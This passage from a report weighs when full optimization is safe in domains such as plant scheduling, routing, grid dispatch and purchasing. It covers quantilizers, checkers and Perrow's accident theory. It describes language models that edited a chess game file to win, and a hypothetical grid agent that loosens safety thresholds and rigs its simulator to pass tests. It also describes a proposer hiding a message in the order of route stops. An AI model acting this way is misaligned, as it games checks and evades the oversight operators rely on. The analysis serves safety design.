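| The limit on mixer time | 12 white | £6,000 | The batches need 480 minutes |

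The solver can prove that each of these plans is optimal, and every plan that fails shows a higher profit than the one that works. The solver would report a problem only if the pigment and mixer limits were both missing, because profit would then have no maximum. A manager who asked an LLM for several versions of the optimization model and kept the most profitable would be favoring versions that leave out constraints.

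How often LLMs make these mistakes is hard to say, because the tests contain mistakes too. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025) reports that 11 experts reviewed the standard test problems by hand, with at least three checking each error. They found relatively high error rates, including wrong reference answers and problems with no valid solution. If one reference answer in five were wrong, a perfect modeller would score only about 80%. The survey provides a corrected collection, but it also found that the tests mainly cover simple cases, so a high score would be weak evidence that an LLM can correctly model an airline.

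An LLM might also catch things that a human modeller forgets. Its training data probably covers factories that clean equipment between products, so it might have brought up the wash. *Opt-Verifier* uses such knowledge by comparing each new problem with a similar standard one to find constraints missing from the description. An LLM could therefore narrow the model gap in common situations but still miss details peculiar to one plant.

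Having an LLM write the model also weakens one protection against an optimizer that acts against human control. In the earlier example, the paint plant's solver locked out the manager only after someone had added interruptions and a lock to the model. An LLM with access to the plant's records might add both without hostile intent, because the records show that interruptions cost money. But the model would still list its variables explicitly, so a manager who read it would see the lock. This is a good reason to have an LLM write a model that people can inspect instead of asking it directly for a plan.

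### Chess with access to the whole computer

A chess engine searches far more deeply than any person can, but it can only output a move. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a game, and more computing power would not add another. In 2025, Palisade Research asked language models to beat a strong chess program and gave them general access to a computer. Some of them altered the game instead of winning it on the board.

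The models had the same task as a chess engine but more available actions. Because they could run commands, they could also reach a winning position by changing the file that stored the position. They did not have to search harder than an engine to find this option. They were also much weaker players, so an ordinary win was less likely and the shortcut was comparatively attractive.

The models changed something the task was supposed to hold fixed, which is closer to acting against human control than anything an exact solver does. It is still far from resisting shutdown or gathering resources. But it shows that a narrow goal does not confine a system with broad access, and that the rules of chess offer no protection unless the software enforces them.

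### AI agents in simulated businesses

Running a business gives an AI model many more actions than playing chess. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an LLM runs a simulated vending machine for a long period. Its score is its net worth at the end, counting its cash, the money still in the machine and the wholesale value of unsold stock. For comparison, one person did the task for five hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold the most among the early-2025 models, but even the best models sold nothing in some runs.

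Researchers have since made such tests longer and more competitive. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a second version of Vending-Bench that covers a simulated year, and an Arena in which several agents run competing vending machines. Other benchmarks simulate supermarkets and online shops.

Net worth is an incomplete objective in the sense of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Paying a £2 refund lowers net worth by £2, but refusing it lowers net worth only if the simulated customers then buy less. An agreement with a rival to keep prices high would raise both sellers' scores.

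The beer game, a classic exercise in supply-chain management, tests how agents deal with business partners. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) describes a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory that each order stock from the next firm up the chain. Their shared goal is to meet demand at the lowest total cost. Deliveries take time, and small changes in customer demand tend to cause large swings in orders further up the chain, a pattern called the bullwhip effect.

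Orders swing partly because players forget what they have already ordered. Suppose a retailer wants 40 crates in total, has 10 on the shelf and is waiting for 30. It needs no more, but a player who looks only at the shelf orders another 30. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) reviews experiments showing that people make this mistake even when demand is predictable and prices are constant, and that LLMs make it too. In one study, the LLMs' orders varied widely between runs of the same game, and the researchers added limits such as budget caps to prevent panic buying. In another study, agents that negotiated with one another reduced the swings.

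*MANGO Arena* (November 2026) compared three LLMs, DeepSeek, GLM and Luna, with simple scripted rules. Each LLM made 288 decisions, some under normal conditions and some during a disruption. All three met at least 94% of customer demand in every game, but the supply chain as a whole scored worse than under the scripted rules in five of the six combinations of model and condition.

The agents mostly lost points by ordering in bursts. One retailer run by Luna placed orders of 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0. These average 10.5, so steady orders of 10 or 11 would have bought about the same amount. The game had no fixed cost per order that could have justified the bursts.

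The agents in *MANGO Arena* behaved well towards their partners. A screen for side deals found none, and in most messages the agents shared their own orders, stock or forecasts, which the rules allow. But the beer game gives a player much less reason to deceive its partners than a market in which rivals compete for the same customers. The agents' good conduct is therefore weak evidence of how agents with competing goals would behave.

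The poor scores look surprising because in Baek's study an LLM wrote inventory algorithms as good as the best available. The LLMs and games were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a company may do better by having an LLM write an ordering rule than by letting it place each order. The company can also test a rule on thousands of simulated months before using it, as Google tested the rule for Borg.

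### Is the task narrow, or the optimizer?

People who distrust hard optimization can argue that "narrow" describes the task and not the optimizer. A routing solver is as narrow as its task, but an LLM given the same task still contains information about dispatchers, passwords and rival companies. The argument for trusting a solver because its model leaves out its operators therefore does not apply to an LLM.

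This seems right, but that doesn't mean every use of an LLM in a narrow domain is as risky as giving it a whole computer. A company can let the LLM propose plans in a fixed format and have an exact checker reject any that break a constraint. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), another study that used AlphaEvolve, makes a similar point about mathematics. Once the checker is correct, the code that proposes answers can use any method. The mathematicians still have to make sure the score reflects what they want.

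In the paint plant, a plan is two whole numbers, and only 30 plans pass the original checks. By choosing the plan, a hostile superintelligence could do no more damage than the worst of those 30 would cause. The manager can narrow the choice further by requiring a proof that the plan is nearly optimal. Three plans pass if the plan must be within 4% of the optimum, and only one passes at 1%, so the proposer no longer has any influence over what the plant makes. That plan overruns because of the forgotten wash, but an honest solver would have returned it too.

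In this case, hard optimization makes an untrustworthy proposer safer, because it leaves it no choices that could serve another purpose. Larger problems leave more choices. The van with 20 customers has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible routes. If one in a billion is within 1% of the best, the proposer can choose among 2.4 billion near-best routes. It could pick ones that pass a particular shop, or encode a message of about 31 bits in the order of each day's stops. The company could prevent this by having an ordinary program pick at random among near-best routes, much as in quantilization, or by replacing the LLM's plan with one from an exact solver.

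The arrangement fails if the LLM also writes the checker's model, because the model may omit the constraint that a bad plan breaks. The company needs someone else to review the model, mainly for missing constraints. The arrangement also depends on the plan being the only thing that leaves the system. That assumption about computers and networks can be wrong, as it was for Anthropic's supposedly isolated test systems.

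Businesses also want general AI models for work that doesn't fit into a fixed format, such as negotiating with a supplier after a missed delivery. An agent that does this over several months never submits a complete plan, so a checker can only test one action at a time. In *MANGO Arena*, the software that ran the game blocked nine of the 864 decisions by the three LLMs, not counting failed calls to them. It let Luna order 24 units twice in a row and then none, because the harm to the supply chain came from the pattern rather than any single order.

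## Which features of a domain make full optimization tolerable

A company can check a van's route in advance, but it can't do that with months of negotiation. Researchers have drawn up several lists of features that help explain such differences, though none was meant to test whether a domain can tolerate full optimization.

### Criteria for a first demonstration

Dalrymple set some criteria for ARIA's first demonstration to keep the model gap small, such as solid science and predictable outcomes. He also wanted a problem that came in a range of sizes, from trivial to too large for current methods, and data free of bias (or a plan for dealing with it). The domain should be one where doubts about reliability were holding back automation and where the possible benefits were hundreds of millions of pounds a year. His candidates included power dispatch and last-mile delivery routing, but also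 epidemiology and research planning.

A company could also fall back on the existing controller that he wanted for comparison. But the criteria about reliability and scale favour domains where failure would be costly. That makes sense for a funder who wants to show that the tools matter, but in a safety test high stakes would count against a domain. The criteria also don't cover what the optimizer's output can change or how much slack its plans leave. Crew rostering would probably meet most of the criteria, yet IndiGo still had to cancel thousands of flights.

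### Bounds on an agent

Before joining ARIA, Dalrymple, who is known online as davidad, had a more ambitious plan. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, explain that AI systems would help people build a detailed model of the world, and people would then use it to train and verify an AI that sets tasks for narrower agents. Several bounds would apply to these agents:

- **Time:** an agent's reward turns negative if it has not shut down smoothly by a deadline, perhaps a minute for a narrow agent and a week for the AI that supervises it.
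- **Space:** the agent works within one part of the environment.
- **Role:** it works at one level of abstraction, so an agent that plans a warehouse does not also steer the forklifts.
- **Influence:** several agents have to agree before anything happens, like the triple computers in some aircraft.

Further bounds limit an agent's complexity and require it to respect the boundaries of people and organizations.

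These bounds mainly serve to stop a powerful agent from acting against human control. Dalrymple describes the time limit as a shutdown timer, not a shutdown button, and it lets people start again if they dislike the result. An exact solver already meets the first three bounds in most uses, because it returns a plan for one task and stops.

The bounds do less to prevent ordinary operational failures. A monthly crew roster covers a limited time, one airline and one kind of decision, but it can still strand hundreds of thousands of passengers. Requiring several agents to agree helps only if they make different mistakes. If three agents each wrongly approve one bad plan in 100, independently, all three will approve only one bad plan in a million. But three exact solvers using the paint plant's original model would all choose the same plan, which would not allow for the wash.

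### Complexity and coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on the theory, explains that Perrow's theory classifies systems by how their parts interact and how tightly those parts are coupled.

On an assembly line, interactions are linear, so a failure in the middle does not combine unexpectedly with one near the end. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has more complex interactions. In a tightly coupled system, steps can't be delayed or reordered, and there is little slack. A dam has linear interactions but is tightly coupled, while a university has complex interactions but is loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher.

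Perrow argued that a system with both complex interactions and tight coupling will eventually have what he called a normal accident, in which small failures combine in a way nobody foresaw. The accident at Three Mile Island combined four failures, and staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. Three had happened before, and the fourth involved a newly installed safety device.

Normal accident theory was a guide to which technologies society should abandon, scale back or redesign. It covers fewer disasters than its name suggests. In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents*, Perrow reserves the term "normal accident" for accidents that happen although everyone tries very hard to be safe, and he excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima. IndiGo's collapse would not qualify either, because the airline prepared so poorly. The theory also concerns failures that coincide by chance, so it does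 not cover JPMorgan's traders, who deliberately looked for weaknesses.

Optimization can change how tightly a domain is coupled. *Accidents, Normal* notes that tight coupling often makes a system cheaper and faster to run, so a solver that gives slack no value will tighten the coupling. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives the example of a highly optimized global supply chain that a minor disruption could cause to collapse. A company should therefore rate a domain as it will be after optimization. For example, an airline that looks loosely coupled today may become tightly coupled once a solver removes its spare hours.

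### Five questions

The following test is this report's own and combines these lists with the mechanisms described earlier. It is not an established standard, and nobody has measured how well it predicts failures.

1. **State space:** can staff check every situation the model represents, either one at a time or by assuming the worst?
2. **Human coupling:** will people change their behaviour because of the plan, or have to organize their lives around it?
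3. **Actuation scope:** does software restrict the output to a fixed format, and how much can that output change before someone can stop it?
4. **Reversibility:** can staff undo a bad plan before it does most of its harm?
5. **Listed failures:** can someone list the failures that matter and require every plan to survive them?

One favorable feature of a domain can make up for the lack of another. A delivery company doesn't need a complete list of failures if a bad route takes one van out of service for a day, but a grid operator does because it can't undo a blackout.

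The list of failures can be fairly crude. Kolly and Segerie give Dalrymple's example of protecting someone's hearing, which requires limiting the sound to 80 decibels but no understanding of music. They also warn that relying on such partial conditions for decades could be risky.

A clean safety record does not show that a domain can tolerate full optimization, because luck may have prevented a disaster. According to *Accidents, Normal*, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly as the one at Bhopal, which killed thousands of people in India in 1984. The other conditions for a disaster, such as an unfavorable wind or a nearby population, happened to be absent.

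The question about the state space has some mathematical support. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a very capable agent that maximizes a fixed objective, and ask how much that objective must contain about what its designer wants. For the agent's results to stay above a chosen safety threshold, they prove that

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r) \ge \frac{1}{p}\,D$$

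The left-hand side is the information, in bits, that the agent's objective $\hat r$ contains about the designer's true preferences $r^*$. $D$ grows as the threshold rises above what the agent would achieve with a random objective. $p$ is a capable agent's average chance, over the environments it might face, of bringing about the single outcome it is most likely to be able to achieve.

In a large, open environment, any particular outcome is very unlikely to be possible, so $p$ is tiny and the designer may have to specify millions or billions of safe outcomes. In the paint plant, the manager can carry out any of the 30 plans, so $p$ is 1, and marking each plan as safe or unsafe takes at most 30 bits. Staff could find every plan that overruns by trying all 30, which would take six working weeks.

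The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are unrelated, which is rarely true. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of similar outcomes and expect the difficulty to remain. Even if it does, the result gives little reason to worry about domains as small as the paint plant.

### Six domains

The table applies the five questions to six domains. In the last column, a high rating means the design does little to rule out the danger, not that the danger is likely.

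| Domain | Ordinary operational failure | Acting against human control |
|---|---|---|
| Truck routing by a solver | Low. A bad route usually costs one van one day, and staff can measure the travel times. | Very low. The output is an order of stops, and the model has no variables for the operators. |
| Grid dispatch under N-1 | Moderate. Plans survive the listed failures, but a blackout can spread in seconds if the grid model is wrong. | Very low. Each run covers about ten minutes and only sets the output of power stations. |
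| Crew rostering by a solver | High without a required reserve, moderate with one. Delays spread through shared crews, who also have to live by the roster. | Very low. The output is a list of duties, which planners can check weeks ahead. |
| Building cooling by a learned controller | Low. Rooms usually warm slowly, and the old controls can take over. | Low, provided the controller can't reach the switch that turns it off. |
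| Retail pricing by a learning program | High. Rivals and customers respond, and overcharged customers rarely get their money back. | Moderate. It can only set prices, but repeated runs may reward influence over people. |
| Purchasing by an autonomous agent | High. Suppliers can exploit it, and the company may be unable to cancel a contract. | High. Nobody can list everything its choices depend on, and it can spend money and send messages. |

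These ratings are judgements, and a reasonable person could rate several items one step higher or lower. The failures at IndiGo and in Spain helped shape the questions, which is partly why the ratings fit those failures, so the fit is not independent evidence for the test.

On these ratings, full optimization is tolerable for truck routes and building cooling, and for dispatch as long as someone other than the operator enforces the N-1 rule. It could also be tolerable for crew rostering if the airline or its regulator set a minimum reserve. A retailer could limit how far and how often prices change, but that would not stop rival pricing programs from converging on high prices. The purchasing agent needs a narrower task, such as proposing orders in a fixed format for a person or an exact checker to approve.

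Two systems in the same domain can have different ratings. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and gets a better score for fewer outages. Most outages in their example are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. This agent works in the same domain as a dispatch solver but would rate high in both columns, because it can change the safety limits and the tests that are supposed to check them.

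### How a quantilizer limits rare disasters

If a domain does badly on the test, the company could keep the optimizer but make it optimize less hard. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists Taylor's quantilizer among designs that might prevent an AI from exploiting a flawed objective even if nobody detects the bad behaviour during training.

A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the purchases a company's staff would make. As Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out, this can multiply the probability of any action by at most $1/q$:

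$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_Q[\text{cost}] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[\text{cost}]$$

Here $D(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ in the trusted distribution, $Q(a)$ is its probability under the quantilizer, and the cost is any harm the objective leaves out.

Suppose one purchase in a million would ruin the company and cost it £100 million, and the other purchases have no hidden cost. Buying at random from the trusted distribution has an expected hidden cost of £100. If the ruinous purchase also looks like the best bargain, a hard optimizer that considers every option will choose it. With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer picks it at most once in 10,000 purchases, so its expected hidden cost is up to £10,000, which is 100 times that of random buying but one ten-thousandth that of hard optimization.

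The company would be tempted to lower $q$ because the bargains would look better at $q = 0.0001$, but the chance of ruin could then be as high as 1%. *Embedded Agency* warns that lowering $q$ seems to improve performance, possibly until a sudden failure. It also asks where a trusted distribution would come from.

The protection also weakens when the agent makes a series of choices. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For example, if an exploit takes three unusual steps and the agent quantilizes each step separately with $q = 0.01$, the exploit can become a million ($100^3$) times more likely.

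Even for a single choice, the bound is useful only if the worst action is much more harmful than the average one. Suppose a delivery route has an average hidden cost of £5, and the worst possible route costs £500. The quantilizer's expected cost is then at most £500, and so is the solver's. Carey similarly finds, in a more general setting, that quantilization offers the best guarantee when hidden losses have no limit but hidden gains do. When losses have a limit and gains do not, the best guarantee comes from either plain optimization or imitation. This is a good reason to optimize fully in domains where a bad plan can do only a little damage.

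Carey also tried the method in three simulated tasks. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to move forward, but its score rewarded leaning forward, and a hard optimizer learned to lean until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than hard optimizers on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the leaning task and did somewhat worse in the other two.

AI developers often instead penalize a model for moving too far from the behaviour of an earlier model, usually measuring the distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors in the reward have a heavy tail, a model can obtain an enormous reward despite this penalty while being no more useful than the earlier model.

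The KL penalty can fail to prevent a rare exploit. Raising the exploit's probability from one in a billion to 1% adds only about 0.15 to the KL divergence. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has a much larger divergence from the original behaviour, about 4.6, but it can't raise the exploit's probability above one in ten million. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they measured, but they expect that future sources of reward could have heavier tails.

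An agent that optimizes mildly might also hand its job to something that optimizes hard. Arbital points out that an agent that only has to reach a target may build a maximizer, since a maximizer would reach the target too. A quantilizer is less likely to do this if delegation is rare in its trusted distribution. But this protects a purchasing agent only weakly if the staff it imitates already give much of their work to AI.

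### Why it adds no spare line

Quantilization limits rare disasters, but usually many of the plans that score best have too little slack. The city in the earlier example needs 180 MW and has two 100 MW lines, so a plan is secure only if it takes no more than 100 MW from the cheaper, remote station.

Suppose the trusted distribution is uniform over remote outputs from 0 to 180 MW. A plan drawn at random from it has a 56% chance of being secure. The cheapest 1% of plans all take more than 178 MW from the remote station, so none of them is secure. The quantilizer can choose a secure plan only if $q$ is above 44%. The N-1 constraint excludes all insecure plans, so a hard optimizer can find the cheapest secure one.

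A distribution based on operators who already followed the N-1 rule would contain only secure plans, but then the security would come from the rule.

Crew rosters have the same problem. Spare captains cost money, so an airline that picks at random from the cheapest 1% of its past rosters will mostly get rosters with few spare captains. Requiring 5% of captains to be in reserve adds the slack directly. A targeted constraint is therefore safer and easier to budget for when the failure is known. Quantilization is more useful for the purchasing agent, whose worst options may be rare and unlike anything on a list. A company could use both by quantilizing among the plans that satisfy its constraints.

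### When a rating goes out of date

The best argument against the test is that it is applied to a domain at one moment, while companies keep changing their optimizers. Suppose a routing program passes. The next year the company lets it choose delivery days, then send customers messages suggesting a different day, then offer discounts to those who agree. Each change is small and has a good business reason, but the program now sets prices and sends messages meant to influence customers. UPS extended its optimization from the order of stops to the loading of vans, and Google planned to widen the operating range of its cooling program.

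Human review can also weaken without anyone deciding to remove it. If one plan in 1,000 is bad, a planner who approves one roster a month will see a bad one about every 83 years, so after a few years the planner has had almost no practice at rejecting a bad roster. A dispatcher who approves a plan every five minutes would see a bad one every three or four days, but would have very little time to recognize it.

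Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that general AI systems need a limit on optimization set on principle, because nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimization starts to do harm. They add that a deployed system changes the environment its training data came from, and that this effect grows with the system's influence. If they are right, a system's success could make a good rating no longer valid.

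The argument about a hidden breaking point is weaker for an exact solver with a fixed model, since the solver has already reached the optimum. The argument applies again whenever the company enlarges the model, and it applies fully to the purchasing agent.

Systems can become less dangerous as they change. *Accidents, Normal* reports that almost all the systems that began both complex and tightly coupled later became simpler or more loosely coupled. Air traffic control did so by adding separation rules and narrow routes. But the article also describes competitive pressure to run risky systems "hotter, faster, bigger", and a company that buys an optimizer to cut costs is likely to feel that pressure.

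A company can reduce the problem by repeating the test whenever it changes the program's data, its permitted outputs or the way people approve its plans. It should compare each new version with the one that first passed, because a series of small changes could each pass a comparison with last month's version and still add up to a large one. It can also test its reviewers by occasionally slipping in a plan with a known fault. These checks depend on honest answers, and in a delivery company the manager who wants to extend the program may also be the person who answers the five questions.
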